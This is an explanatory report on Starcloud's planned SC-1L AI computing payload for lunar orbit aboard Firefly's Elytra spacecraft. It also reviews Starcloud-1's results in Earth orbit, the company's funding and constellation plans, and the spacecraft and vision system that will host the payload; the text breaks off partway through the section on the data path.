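# Starcloud's AI computing payload for lunar orbit

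## What have Starcloud and Firefly announced?

SC-1L is a computer for artificial intelligence (AI) that the American company Starcloud plans to operate in orbit around the Moon. It will travel on Elytra, a spacecraft from the Texas company Firefly Aerospace, no earlier than 2028. In lunar orbit, it will process data from Elytra's vision system and send the results to Earth. Starcloud eventually wants to run data centers in space, and SC-1L will test one part of that plan by showing whether powerful computing hardware can do useful work as far away as the Moon.

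Firefly Aerospace announced the agreement on 30 September 2026 in a press release titled "Firefly Aerospace Signs Starcloud as Commercial Customer, Demonstrating Data Center Capabilities Around the Moon". Some coverage is dated 1 October, partly because of time zones. *Starcloud's AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (Boyle, 2026) broke the news in the Seattle outlet GeekWire at 6:14 p.m. on 30 September, when it was already October in Europe. The most detailed press account, *Starcloud отправит ИИ-модуль на лунную орбиту на борту космического аппарата Firefly Aerospace* (Darth Sahara, 2026), appeared the next day on the Russian technology site iXBT, with GeekWire as its source.

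Firefly has said the mission will launch "no earlier than 2028", so a launch in 2029 would be consistent with everything it has said. Firefly used the same words seven weeks later, on 17 November, when it announced another customer on the same flight (Schnautz, 2026, *Firefly Aerospace Adds QASCOM as Commercial Customer on Elytra for Lunar Orbit*). Comoglio (2026), in *Firefly Aerospace and Starcloud Plan Lunar AI Computing Mission*, wrote that the companies had agreed to deploy the payload "by 2028", which makes 2028 the latest date instead of the earliest. NASA's *CLPS Flight* listing gives 2028 and no month.

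The caption under Boyle's picture calls the payload SC-1, while Darth Sahara writes SC-1L throughout. The caption probably dropped the L, since Darth Sahara was working from GeekWire's story. SC-1L is the clearer name, because "SC-1" is easy to mistake for an abbreviation of Starcloud-1, the satellite the company already has in Earth orbit.

### The companies and the flight

Starcloud is a private company in Redmond, Washington. According to Wikipedia's *Starcloud* article, it was founded in January 2024 as Lumen Orbit by Philip Johnston, Adi Oltean and Ezra Feilden, who between them had worked at McKinsey, SpaceX, Microsoft and Airbus. It raised $250 million in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*). It has asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to deploy up to 88,000 satellites as orbital data centers.

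Firefly Aerospace was founded in 2017, has its factories in central Texas and trades on the Nasdaq. It builds rockets, the Elytra line of orbital spacecraft and a robotic Moon lander called Blue Ghost, which in March 2025 made the first successful Moon landing by a commercial company. The lunar version of Elytra, called Elytra Dark, will carry SC-1L.

The flight, Blue Ghost Mission 3, is bound for the Gruithuisen Domes, a region on the Moon's near side that no mission has explored. NASA is the main customer through Commercial Lunar Payload Services (CLPS), its program for paying companies to deliver its equipment to the Moon. Firefly Aerospace announced the $179 million contract in December 2024, almost two years before the Starcloud agreement.

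Schnautz counts eight payloads on the mission, six of them under CLPS. Firefly Aerospace's *Mission to the Moon's Gruithuisen Domes* page lists three customers: NASA, Starcloud and the navigation company QASCOM. The two commercial payloads are therefore SC-1L and COLLINS, a navigation experiment that QASCOM developed on behalf of the Italian Space Agency. COLLINS counts as commercial because, according to Schnautz, it flies under a contract with Firefly, whereas an earlier QASCOM instrument flew under a NASA contract. Starcloud is also Firefly's customer, so SC-1L's place on the flight is not evidence that NASA wants computing in lunar orbit or has looked into whether SC-1L will work.

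### Some basic concepts

Starcloud's work so far has been in low Earth orbit, the band of orbits up to about 2,000 km above the ground. The Moon is roughly 384,000 km away, nearly two hundred times as far as the top of that band. A spacecraft in lunar orbit circles the Moon and travels with it around the Earth. The change of orbit affects almost every engineering question about SC-1L, from radio links to radiation, and is the main difference between this test and Starcloud's work with its first satellite.

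A payload is the equipment a spacecraft carries to do a job, as opposed to the machinery that keeps the spacecraft running. A *hosted* payload belongs to one organization but rides on a spacecraft that another operates, using the host's electricity, radio and ability to point in a chosen direction. Firefly Aerospace advertises both delivery to lunar orbit and hosting there on Elytra. Hosting lets Starcloud, a young company, get a computer to the Moon without building an engine, solar panels or a long-range antenna. But the computer can use only what Elytra can spare, and according to Darth Sahara, the experiment starts only after Blue Ghost's main mission is over.

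The payload's AI chips are presumably graphics processing units, or GPUs, though neither company has named a chip for SC-1L in the accounts above. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images for video games. Drawing an image requires many simple calculations at the same time, and so does running a neural network, which is why most AI models now run on GPUs. The chips can be used for both training and inference. In training, a computer works through examples repeatedly and adjusts the model's internal values, which may number in the billions, to improve the model's output. In inference, the values stay fixed and the finished model processes new input. For example, it might take a picture and return a list of the objects in it.

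Starcloud has done both training and inference in Earth orbit, where its satellite Starcloud-1 trained a small language model and ran a version of Google's Gemini. According to isstracker.pl's *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, the satellite weighs 60 kg and carries an Nvidia H100 GPU. For SC-1L, Darth Sahara mentions only "high-performance computing" on data from Solux, Firefly's vision system for navigating and for tracking objects where there is no satellite navigation. Processing images from Solux sounds like inference. Nothing in the description requires training, but it doesn't rule it out either.

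Edge computing means processing data on a computer beside the sensor before sending it on. For example, a security camera can send an alert when a person appears instead of transmitting all its footage. For its Ocula service, Firefly plans to photograph the Moon with telescopes on Elytra and put an Nvidia Jetson, a compact computer for AI work, next to them. The usual approach is to send all the raw images to Earth and spend weeks or months processing them there. According to NVIDIA, the Jetson will instead select what a customer needs and transmit only that. Firefly had already announced an agreement with Klepsydra Technologies in April 2024 to demonstrate edge computing in space.

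An orbital data center, by contrast, is one or more satellites intended mainly to run computing work for users, most of whom would be on Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* traces the interest to electricity. Some developers on the ground already build their own power supply because the grid can't serve them, and once they are off the grid, orbit becomes another location to consider. SpaceX has applied to operate up to a million data center satellites, and Google has a project, Suncatcher, to put its own AI chips in orbit. Much less is in orbit so far. Forethought counts 12 operational satellites in China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, which have run a model from Alibaba.

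### What is public about SC-1L

The outline of the agreement is clear enough, but most of the specification is missing. The table shows what Darth Sahara's account and Firefly's mission pages establish on seven points, and what they leave open.

| Item | Public | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Hardware for high-performance AI computing | Maker, model and number of chips |
| Power | As a hosted payload, SC-1L draws on Elytra's supply | Watts, and hours of operation per day |
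| Mass | Nothing | Kilograms and dimensions |
| Price | Starcloud is a commercial customer of Firefly | The sum, and what it covers |
| Orbit | Around the Moon, on Elytra Dark | Altitude and inclination |
| Software | Input from Solux, results to Earth | The AI models and the tasks |
| Criteria for success | Process data in lunar orbit and return the results | Any threshold for speed, accuracy or duration |

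The empty cells in the first two rows matter most. SC-1L may carry an H100, as Starcloud-1 did, or something like Nvidia's Jetson, which Firefly already works with on Ocula. An H100 is a server chip that companies buy by the thousand for the largest AI projects on Earth, while a Jetson goes into robots and drones. The choice affects how much electricity SC-1L needs, how much heat it has to get rid of and how impressive it would be if it worked. Starcloud's record with the H100 makes the larger chip a reasonable guess, but it's still a guess, so any calculation about SC-1L's power or cooling has to start from an assumption.

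The only price available is the $179 million that NASA is paying for the delivery to the Domes. That covers a lander and the delivery of NASA's instruments to the surface, so it doesn't indicate what Starcloud will pay. Starcloud's payload is a box on the side of the orbiter, which should cost the company a small fraction of that amount.

Darth Sahara describes the task as checking that high-performance processing is possible in lunar orbit and that the results can reach Earth. Taken literally, SC-1L would succeed if it processed a single image from Solux and sent back the result, or if it ran every day for years. The companies could truthfully announce either as a success, though engineers would learn very different things from each. Schnautz gives COLLINS a planned operating period of six months with an option to extend, whereas SC-1L is due to start after Blue Ghost's main mission and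 has no stated operating period. Firefly expects Elytra itself to work in lunar orbit for at least five years, so it should be able to host a long test if Starcloud wants one.

### A computing payload or a data center?

Boyle's story calls SC-1L an "AI computing payload" in its headline, a "prototype data center" in its summary line and an "AI data center" in its browser-tab title. Firefly's release uses the phrase "data center capabilities". Darth Sahara stresses that SC-1L is a technology demonstration and not a full lunar data center. All of these descriptions refer to the same box on the side of Elytra, and none is exactly false. But a reader who has seen only the words "data center" will picture something the known facts don't support.

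The only announced source of data for SC-1L, a prototype data center bound for the Moon, is a vision system on the same spacecraft. This makes it edge computing, in which the computer is placed where the data is. In most plans for orbital data centers, users on Earth would instead send their work up to computers placed where electricity is available. A data center on the ground holds many computers, stores its users' data, keeps running when individual machines fail, and takes in work from people who may never know where it is. SC-1L has no announced customers, storage capacity or hourly price, and it isn't clear that it needs them.

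SC-1L is a hosted payload that relies on Elytra for power and communications, and neither Starcloud nor Firefly has mentioned storage or outside users for it. By contrast, Fierce Network's *Space data centers* describes Starcloud's next satellite, Starcloud-2, as a complete GPU cluster, due to be in operation by 2027, with persistent storage, its own power and thermal systems and an optical link to Earth.

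Starcloud's first satellite has about one kilowatt of power and five GPUs. In McKinsey's interview *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston, the company's chief executive, said that "calling it a data center is a stretch" and preferred to call it the first satellite with data center–grade GPUs. Johnston thought that with the next satellite, a ten-kilowatt design with several advanced chips in a rack, Starcloud could "plausibly argue" that it had part of a data center in space. Johnston considers a third design, of about 200 kilowatts, the real step. Starcloud plans it for 2028, the earliest year SC-1L could fly.

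By that standard, SC-1L would need about ten kilowatts for the stronger label to be even arguable. No power figure has been published, so nobody outside the two companies can be certain whether it meets the standard. Still, it would be odd if SC-1L had ten times the power of a satellite that Starcloud built around its own computer, because it shares a spacecraft that also has to relay a lander's data, host a navigation experiment and photograph the Moon.

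"Prototype" is the more defensible half of the phrase, since a prototype can be a test of one component. Darth Sahara reports that Starcloud expects to use what it learns from SC-1L in larger computing systems in space. If the chips run properly, Starcloud will know that they can work in lunar orbit. That wouldn't show whether it can also provide storage and steady service at a price customers would pay, and the agreement with Firefly doesn't cover those things.

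## What has Starcloud already done in Earth orbit?

Everything Starcloud has learned from running AI chips in space comes from Starcloud-1, the only satellite it has flown. It reached orbit on 2 November 2025 with an Nvidia H100 on board. In December the company reported that it had trained a small language model on the chip and run a larger one from Google, and by May 2026 it had also claimed to have analyzed radar images. Anyone with an antenna can confirm that the satellite exists and transmits, but the computing is harder to confirm because almost everything known about it comes from Starcloud.

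### The satellite

A SpaceX Falcon 9 launched Starcloud-1 from Cape Canaveral on Bandwagon-4, a flight shared by several customers. The satellite weighs 60 kg and is about the size of a small refrigerator. According to New Space Economy, it uses Corvus-Micro, an existing satellite platform from Astro Digital, which may help explain why the project was so fast and cheap. In a March 2026 announcement carried in SatNow's *Starcloud Raises 170 Million USD Series A at 1.1 Billion USD Valuation*, Starcloud said the project took 21 months and $3 million of early funding from design to launch.

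The satellite launched later than planned. Factories in Space's *Lumen Orbit* (2024), an entry under Starcloud's old name, lists the first launch for May 2025, six months before it happened. Some catalogs still list the satellite as LUMEN-1.

Orbital Radar's *STARCLOUD-1*, a tracking page based on catalog data, puts the satellite at an altitude of 496 to 500 km in early November 2026. It circles Earth about every 95 minutes and never passes farther than 45.4 degrees north or south of the equator. A satellite in this kind of orbit crosses Earth's shadow on most laps and has to run on its battery for up to 36 minutes each time.

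The power supply is less clear. Johnston's figure of about one kilowatt, from the McKinsey interview, is the most direct one available. But in December 2025 GeekWire reported that the next satellite, Starcloud-2, would generate about 100 times as much power as the first. Starcloud-2 is now an 8-kilowatt design, and a hundredth of that is 80 watts. Perhaps the first satellite's solar panels produce about 100 watts on average, and its battery lets it draw a kilowatt for short periods. An H100 uses several hundred watts at full load, so it could then only work in bursts. Or Starcloud may have scaled down Starcloud-2 since December. Without a power budget from Starcloud, it's impossible to tell.

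Johnston has spoken of five GPUs, while Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2025) describes a single-GPU system. These accounts could both make sense if the other four chips are much smaller than the H100.

Starcloud-1's radio is still transmitting. Sonik's *STARCLOUD-1*, a page that collects signals from ground stations, lists 74 attempts to hear the satellite over 30 days, of which 64% succeeded. The latest data arrived on 7 November 2026, a year and five days after launch. The radio doesn't depend on the GPU, though, and could keep transmitting for years after the GPU failed. The most recent evidence that the H100 was working is Johnston's remark about radar images in a spring 2026 interview, but Johnston didn't say when that work took place. Orbital Radar estimates that Starcloud-1 will fall back into the atmosphere in one to three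 years, so it may be gone before SC-1L launches.

### Training a model on Shakespeare

NanoGPT is a short, free program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote so that people could train a language model themselves. It adjusts a model to get better at predicting what comes next in a text. Starcloud used it to train a model on the complete works of Shakespeare, roughly 900,000 words. Before launch, the company had promised in its profile at Y Combinator, the startup accelerator it went through, that the demonstrator would train the first large language model in space.

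Starcloud hasn't said how large the model was or how long it took to train. Karpathy's instructions include a Shakespeare exercise in which a model with about ten million parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, takes about three minutes to train on one A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100. If Starcloud did something similar, the run could have fitted easily into the sunlit part of a single orbit.

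GeekWire printed one sample of the trained model's output: "They can it like you from me speak." The sentence is made of English words but is ungrammatical. One would expect roughly this from a very small model that is working properly, so the bad grammar is no reason to suspect that the chip made errors.

Companies train commercial language models on thousands of GPUs for weeks. The chips divide the work and must repeatedly combine their results, so the links between them matter as much as the chips do, and one failed machine can hold up the rest. Starcloud-1 has a single H100, so it couldn't test any of this, and the model it trained has no practical use. Data Center Frontier considers the working GPU the milestone, not the training, and that seems right. NanoGPT was a good test because it uses the chip's memory and processors for a real job and produces something a person can read, but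 almost any program that did so would have worked.

Johnston, the chief executive, doesn't seem to see training as Starcloud's main business either. "We're not going to be training any models in space anytime soon," he said in the SpaceNews interview reposted by isstracker.pl, because it would require docking satellites together into a large structure. He also expects training to make up less than 1% of AI work in five years. The company's other statements don't quite match this. Deutscher reports that Starcloud-2 will do both training and inference, and Starcloud told US regulators in February that its future satellites would "train and operate" AI models. The statements might be consistent if the planned training is limited to small jobs such as fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model with some new data. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*,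 lists fine-tuning among the things the company says it has demonstrated in orbit, but gives no details.

### Gemma or Gemini?

Starcloud also ran an already trained model from Google. Starcloud calls it "a version of Gemini" on its page about the satellite, and Johnston used the same phrase in the SpaceNews interview, but GeekWire and Data Center Frontier call it Gemma.

The model that ran on Starcloud's satellite was Gemma, not Gemini. Starcloud's page carries a message from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, congratulating the company on using "our highly efficient open source Gemma models". The model's first published answer also identified it as Gemma. Google developed Gemma from the same research as Gemini, which is presumably what Starcloud has in mind when it mentions Gemini, but they are separate families. Anyone can download a Gemma model and run it on their own computer.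 Gemini is Google's main commercial product, and customers normally reach it through Google's own machines, so running it on a startup's satellite would have required a special arrangement with Google.

Gemma comes in several sizes, and Starcloud hasn't said which it used. The largest available in late 2025 had 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has at least 80 gigabytes of memory, so any of the sizes would have fit. Even a small Gemma would have been far more capable than any model trained on Shakespeare with NanoGPT.

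The public saw a picture of a screen. Someone had typed a request for a witty first statement from an AI in space, and the model replied with a greeting to Earthlings, "a fascinating collection of blue and green". Gemma could have generated the same reply on a laptop. The speed of the answer, the chip's temperature and the number of times Starcloud could repeat the exercise would have been more useful than the text for judging the hardware.

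### Reading radar images

The third task, analyzing synthetic-aperture radar data, is the closest to something a customer might pay for, but the least is publicly known about it. In synthetic-aperture radar, a satellite sends out radio pulses as it moves and combines the echoes into a detailed picture of the ground. This works at night and through cloud, but it produces a lot of data, which then has to wait for a ground station. In December 2025 Johnston told GeekWire that Starcloud-1 would begin analyzing radar data from Capella Space's satellites in 2026, so that users wouldn't "have to wait a few days to downlink all that data".

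By the time of the SpaceNews interview, Johnston was describing Starcloud as the first to do "high-powered inference" on radar data. Starcloud hasn't named the model, and it hasn't said how many images the model processed or whether it was used to detect ships, floods or something else. It's also unclear from Johnston's remark whether the images came from Capella.

The published accounts don't make clear how the images reached Starcloud-1. If a Capella satellite sent it fresh images, and Starcloud-1 analyzed them and sent down a short answer, then Starcloud has demonstrated most of the service it wants to sell. If engineers uploaded old images from the ground, the test shows only that an H100 can run an image model in orbit, which running Gemma there had already made likely.

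| Task | Model and size | Data | Duration | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | NanoGPT, size unknown | Shakespeare's complete works | Unknown | A sample sentence |
| Running a language model | Gemma, up to 27 billion parameters | At least one typed request | Unknown | A picture of the first answer |
| Reading radar images | Unknown | Radar data, with Capella as the planned supplier | Unknown | Johnston's statement that it happened |

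A paying customer would need much more information than this table gives. A shipping insurer, for example, would need to know what share of ships the model misses, how soon results arrive after an image is taken, and how many days a month the service is down. Johnston says this sort of work can earn 100 or even 1,000 times as much per GPU hour as ordinary computing on the ground. That could be true of a reliable service, but nobody outside the company can yet judge whether Starcloud-1 would have provided one.

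### How much could outsiders check?

There is good independent evidence that the satellite itself is in orbit. In February 2026, a contributor to SatNOGS, a network of amateur ground stations that share what they receive, used ten observations over 36 hours to match Starcloud-1's signal to one object in the public catalog (SatNOGS, *Suggested Edit for Satellite*, 2026). Such matches are possible because the frequency of a satellite's signal drops slightly as it passes overhead, like the pitch of a passing siren, in a pattern that depends on its orbit. The satellite also appears in government records. Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)* gives its file number under the US experimental licensing system and mentions that the company coordinates with NASA to keep it clear of crewed space stations.

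None of this shows whether the computer inside worked. An outsider would need data from the H100 to confirm that it ran, and Starcloud hasn't released any. Hassabis and Karpathy both publicly congratulated the company, and each would know what his own software can do, but neither mentioned checking the results. Nvidia made the chip and has been an investor in Starcloud since August 2026, so its support isn't independent confirmation.

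There is still little reason to doubt the basic claims, which are modest. Running NanoGPT or Gemma on an H100 is routine if the chip has power, stays cool enough and starts up, and thousands of students have done the equivalent on the ground. A false claim would also have been a foolish risk for a company about to ask investors and US government agencies for money.

The more serious gap is in reliability data. Johnston says that Starcloud has "an enormous amount of telemetry" on how the chips behave in space, which presumably includes how many hours each chip has run, how often it crashed and how many errors radiation caused. Those numbers would be the best available guide to how SC-1L might fare, much better than the list of firsts, and Starcloud could publish them without building anything new.

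### Starcloud-2 and the satellites after it

The plans for Starcloud-2 have changed several times. When Johnston spoke to GeekWire in December 2025, it was a single satellite due to launch in October 2026 with several H100s, one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips and hardware from a large cloud company he wouldn't name. In the spring interview, the launch was eight months away, around the turn of the year. By August 2026, according to Dina, the company had booked two Starcloud-2 satellites of 8 kilowatts each on shared flights in 2027.

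The pair's planned customers include US government agencies, and Johnston says signed contracts will cover the satellite's cost. The satellite will also be the first to carry Starcloud's large folding radiator, which is designed to remove heat from the chips.

Starcloud-3 is the model the company wants to mass-produce. In December 2025 Johnston described a spacecraft of about two tons and 100 kilowatts. By spring the design had grown to three tons and 200 kilowatts, 25 times the power of a Starcloud-2. It needs Starship, the very large rocket that SpaceX is developing, and Johnston expects Starship to begin carrying commercial customers' satellites in "probably 2029 or 2030". That is hard to reconcile with the 2028 date in Starcloud's plan. Deutscher describes a later design, Starcloud-4, with a solar array measured in square miles, but it is still a concept.

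SpaceX is reportedly Starcloud's launch partner, but it is also developing its own satellite, AI1, with about as much computing capacity as Starcloud-3. SpaceX hopes to start mass production as early as the end of 2027. According to Dina, the Falcon 9, which launched Starcloud-1, retires in 2028. Starcloud could have to wait for room on a competitor's rocket, with no obvious alternative.

### Money, NASA and the 88,000 satellites

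Investors have continued to back Starcloud. By December 2025 it had raised about $34 million. On 30 March 2026 it announced another $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Benchmark and EQT (Starcloud, 2026). On 21 August it added $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, which brought the total to $450 million. The investment firm Manhattan West led this extension, and Nvidia and Cisco Investments joined as new backers. Starcloud flew no new satellite between the two rounds, so the doubled valuation reflects what investors expect of the later satellites.

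The August money is for production lines, engineering with Nvidia and future launches. Starcloud built its first satellite on $3 million and then raised 150 times as much, so it is unlikely to abandon SC-1L, a small lunar payload, for lack of cash, at least before 2028.

NASA made an unfunded technology agreement with Starcloud in June 2026, so the agreement doesn't make the agency a paying customer. Under such agreements, NASA usually offers its specialists' time or the use of its test facilities. That access can be valuable to a young company, and the agreement suggests that someone at NASA finds the technology worth some attention.

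The most ambitious part of the plan is the 88,000 satellites that Starcloud (2026) proposed in a filing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on 4 February. They would fly at altitudes of 600 to 850 km in orbits that follow the line between day and night, where sunlight is almost continuous. Starcloud-1, by contrast, regularly passes through Earth's shadow. The new satellites would send data by laser to other companies' networks, such as SpaceX's Starlink, which would relay it to the ground.

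Starcloud's planned 88,000 satellites, at 200 kilowatts each, would total 17.6 gigawatts, which Starcloud rounds up to 20. Orbital Radar's figures imply that about 19,000 active satellites are in orbit today, so the constellation would have more than four times that number. Starcloud's *FCC Form 312* lists an operating life of five years for each satellite. To maintain the full constellation, Starcloud would have to replace 17,600 satellites a year, or about 48 a day.

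The FCC accepted the application for filing on 13 March, according to Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026). Acceptance means only that the review can begin. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, and the American Astronomical Society submitted comments in April. The technical form lists only two satellites, one at 600 km and one at 850 km, which probably stand in for the lowest and highest orbits.

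Crusoe, a data center builder, has agreed to buy 10 gigawatts of power in orbit from Starcloud for five years starting in 2032, at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Starcloud would supply satellites with electricity, cooling and communications, and Crusoe would install its own chips. Johnston values the contract at $13.1 billion, which is consistent with the agreed price and quantity. Delivering that much power would take 50,000 Starcloud-3 satellites, and Starcloud has not yet built any.

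### Where SC-1L comes in

| Step | Launch | Power | Orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | November 2025 | About 1 kW, by Johnston's account | Around Earth, about 500 km up |
| Starcloud-2, two satellites | 2027 | 8 kW each | Around Earth |
| SC-1L | 2028 at the earliest | Unknown | Around the Moon |
| Starcloud-3 | 2028 by plan, 2029 or 2030 by Johnston's estimate for Starship | 200 kW | Around Earth, 600 to 850 km up |

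SC-1L comes after Starcloud-2 and probably before Starcloud-3, but technically it is a side branch. The other steps each add power and lead toward the 88,000 identical satellites close to Earth in the company's FCC application. SC-1L tests operation farther from Earth, which those satellites don't need.

Johnston told GeekWire in December 2025, nine months before the Firefly announcement, that Starcloud was looking at lunar orbits for later satellites. The lunar task also resembles the company's original business. Before it talked of competing with data centers on the ground, Starcloud wanted to process other satellites' data in orbit and send down only the results. The radar work on Starcloud-1 was a first attempt at that, and SC-1L would do much the same with pictures from Solux. The radar work is the closest of Starcloud-1's three tasks to SC-1L's job, but it is the only one with no published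 results.

Starcloud-2 could fill some of that gap if it flies on time. Two satellites working for paying customers during 2027 would produce a reliability record that Starcloud could use to choose the chips and write the software for the Moon. But engineers have to finish a payload well before launch to leave time for testing it and attaching it to the spacecraft. If SC-1L flies in 2028 and Starcloud-2 is delayed again, the company may have to choose the lunar hardware, which it can't replace after launch, based only on its experience with Starcloud-1. It could still update the software by radio.

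## How will the payload reach the Moon, and what will it do there?

SC-1L will travel to the Moon attached to the side of Elytra Dark, which also carries the Blue Ghost lander. Elytra will release the lander in lunar orbit and relay its radio signals while it works on the surface for about two weeks. Starcloud's experiment comes after that. Judging by Firefly's other lunar missions, it could begin about two months after launch, so even with a launch on 1 January 2028, it would start around the beginning of March.

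### The journey

Firefly hasn't named a rocket for the mission. According to Firefly Aerospace's *In-Space Services*, Elytra Dark can fly on Eclipse, the larger of the company's own two rockets, or on other rockets in the class the US government uses for national security launches. Elytra will sit at the bottom of the stack, with Blue Ghost above it and a small rover from Honeybee Robotics at the top.

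The best guide to the route is Blue Ghost Mission 2, which uses the same pair of spacecraft and is due to launch no earlier than 2027. Under the plan in Firefly Aerospace's *America's 1st Mission on the Moon's Far Side*, the spacecraft circle Earth three and a half times at varying altitudes before an engine burn called a translunar injection sends them toward the Moon. Landing comes about 44 days after launch. Evertiq's *Firefly wins $75M subcontract to deliver drones to Moon's south pole* (2026) gives a 45-day transit for a different Elytra mission, so about six weeks seems normal for Firefly.

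Apollo crews reached the Moon in about three days. A robotic mission can take weeks longer because it has no crew to supply, and the extra time lets engineers test the spacecraft and correct its course. Starcloud will probably want to switch SC-1L on briefly on the way to check that it survived the launch, but neither company has mentioned such a test.

The two spacecraft must slow down when they arrive, or they will fly past the Moon. Blue Ghost did this with its own engines on Firefly's first lunar mission. On this mission, Elytra acts as the transfer vehicle, which lets the lander save its propellant for the descent.

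### The landing and the two weeks after it

According to Firefly Aerospace, Elytra will release Blue Ghost in lunar orbit and stay there while the lander descends to the Gruithuisen Domes alone. NASA's *CP-21 Science* also names the lander as the craft that delivers the agency's instruments. Darth Sahara writes that Elytra will deliver Blue Ghost to the domes, but Elytra will carry it only most of the way. The confusion is understandable because on the drone mission, Evertiq reports, Elytra will leave lunar orbit and brake before releasing the drones about 50 km above the south pole.

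The domes appear to consist of silica-rich volcanic rock, which puzzles geologists and could be a sign of water. Lunar-VISE, a set of instruments split between the lander and the rover, will map what the Gamma Dome is made of. A camera system called Heimdall will record how the engine exhaust disturbs the soil during descent, and a robotic arm will scoop up samples. The other three NASA payloads will measure radio waves, neutrons and the performance of new solar cells.

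Firefly Aerospace plans more than 14 days of this work. Daylight lasts about 14 Earth days at most places on the Moon, and a solar-powered lander can operate only briefly after sunset.

During those two weeks, Elytra will relay data between Blue Ghost and Earth. The relay is less critical here than on Mission 2, which lands on the far side, where the Moon blocks all direct radio contact with Earth. The Gruithuisen Domes are on the near side and Earth is always above the horizon there, so Blue Ghost could presumably send at least some data directly to Earth, as it did on its first mission. Firefly's plan still has SC-1L wait until the surface work is over. That is sensible, because NASA is paying for most of the mission and an experimental computer could disturb the spacecraft during that work.

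### Elytra Dark as a host

After Blue Ghost leaves, Elytra will orbit the Moon carrying payloads for a few customers. Firefly says it can tailor the published specifications for its Elytra Dark line, so the Mission 3 vehicle may differ from the figures below.

| Feature | Published for Elytra Dark | Missing from Firefly's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Carries up to 3,300 kg | Its own dimensions and empty mass |
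| Propulsion | Eight thrusters with 1,600 newtons of thrust | Propellant left after Blue Ghost's release |
| Power | Up to 2,400 watts | Area of the solar panels, battery capacity, share for payloads |
| Pointing | Reaction wheels and cold-gas thrusters | Accuracy |
| Radio from lunar orbit | 10 megabits per second to Earth, 125 kilobits per second from Earth | Hours of contact per day |
| Planned life | Five years in lunar orbit | Altitude and inclination of the orbit |

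The nearest thing to a published size is the height of the Mission 2 stack, which is 6.9 meters with both spacecraft in place. The propulsion figures allow a rough estimate of Elytra's mass. A spacecraft's total possible change of speed depends on how fast its exhaust leaves the engine and how much of its mass is propellant:

change of speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with propellant ÷ mass without it)

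Firefly Aerospace says its Elytra spacecraft can change its speed by more than 2,900 meters per second with a 300 kg payload and more than 2,100 with 1,000 kg. Elytra burns MMH and MON-3, two liquids that ignite on contact, and engines of this kind typically have an exhaust speed of about 3,000 meters per second. At that exhaust speed, Firefly's two figures imply that the spacecraft weighs around 850 kg empty and carries 1,900 kg of propellant. With the full 3,300 kg payload, it could then change its speed by about 1,120 meters per second. Firefly's figure for that load is "more than 1,100", so the estimate looks reasonable.

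Mass is unlikely to be SC-1L's main constraint. Even if the payload weighed 60 kg, as much as all of Starcloud-1, it would add only 7% to the estimated empty mass of its host. *On-Orbit Mobility & Services*, an older Firefly Aerospace document, describes Elytra Dark as carrying payloads up to "ESPA Grande" class, an industry standard for small satellites of several hundred kilograms.

Power is scarcer. Firefly doesn't make clear whether the 2,400 watts is the output of the solar panels or what payloads can use, or whether Elytra can sustain it. The spacecraft's own computers, heaters and radio need some of the electricity. If SC-1L carries an H100, the chip alone could take a large share of the rest.

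Firefly also hasn't described how SC-1L will connect to its host, which must provide a mounting point, power at the right voltage and a data link. On a US defense mission, Firefly's smaller Elytra Dawn will host a "universal electrical bus" with a payload interface module. That seems like a step toward standard connections, but nothing links the equipment to SC-1L.

The slow radio link from Earth limits what Starcloud can change after launch. At 125 kilobits per second, sending a 54-gigabyte AI model, the size of the largest Gemma that Starcloud-1 could have run, would take 40 days of continuous transmission. A 100-megabyte model would take less than two hours. Starcloud can send up bug fixes and small models, but it will have to load any large model before launch.

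Elytra will also need propellant for its years in orbit. The Moon's uneven gravity gradually distorts most low orbits, so a spacecraft in one has to correct its path or it will eventually hit the surface. Elytra will be much lighter without the lander, so each correction will use less propellant. How long the propellant lasts depends on how much remains after the journey and on the orbit Firefly chooses.

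### What Solux does

Solux uses cameras to find Elytra's position and orientation from the stars or from features on the lunar surface. It can also detect and track other objects in space.

Solux appears to be Firefly's current name for a system once sold as Sol3 by Space-ng, a small Colorado company that Firefly acquired. GovCon Wire reports that Space-ng began in 2024 as an offshoot of Farm-ng. Space-ng's software has already worked on a Moon landing, that of Blue Ghost in 2025. According to Firefly Aerospace's *Spacecraft Autonomy*, the lander's computer generated simulated images of the terrain and compared them with images from its navigation cameras to determine its position. The software also found craters, rocks and slopes that weren't on any map, and the lander steered around hazards twice on the way down.

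Firefly Aerospace's *Integrated Vision System for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2026), a brochure for Sol3, describes a base unit that weighs less than 0.75 kg and connects to as many as 12 cameras, six at a time. The cameras can sit up to 10 meters from the unit, and their lenses range from a 185-degree fisheye to a narrow 11-degree lens. Elytra's version may have different specifications, and Firefly hasn't said how many cameras it will have or where they will point.

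The base unit already has an AI processor that can do 15 trillion operations per second, enough to run the neural networks Firefly uses to estimate a spacecraft's orientation. The whole unit uses no more than 30 watts. An H100 is more than 100 times as fast at similar low-precision arithmetic, so if SC-1L carries one, it could run much larger models than Solux can. Solux doesn't need SC-1L to navigate, so a failure of SC-1L should leave Elytra's navigation intact.

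### From the camera to Earth

Firefly Aerospace promises that SC-1L will "rapidly transmit" its results to Earth. The brochure's figures let readers trace the data step by step.

Each Sol3 camera has 12.4 megapixels and can take more than 30 frames per second. At 10 bits per pixel, one frame is 124 megabits, or 15.5 megabytes. A second of full-resolution video at 30 frames per second is about 3.7 gigabits, hundreds of times what Elytra can send to Earth in that time.

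The frames go by cable to the base unit, which can compress, analyze or store them. Its one terabyte of storage holds about 64,000 uncompressed frames, or 36 minutes of full-speed video from one camera.

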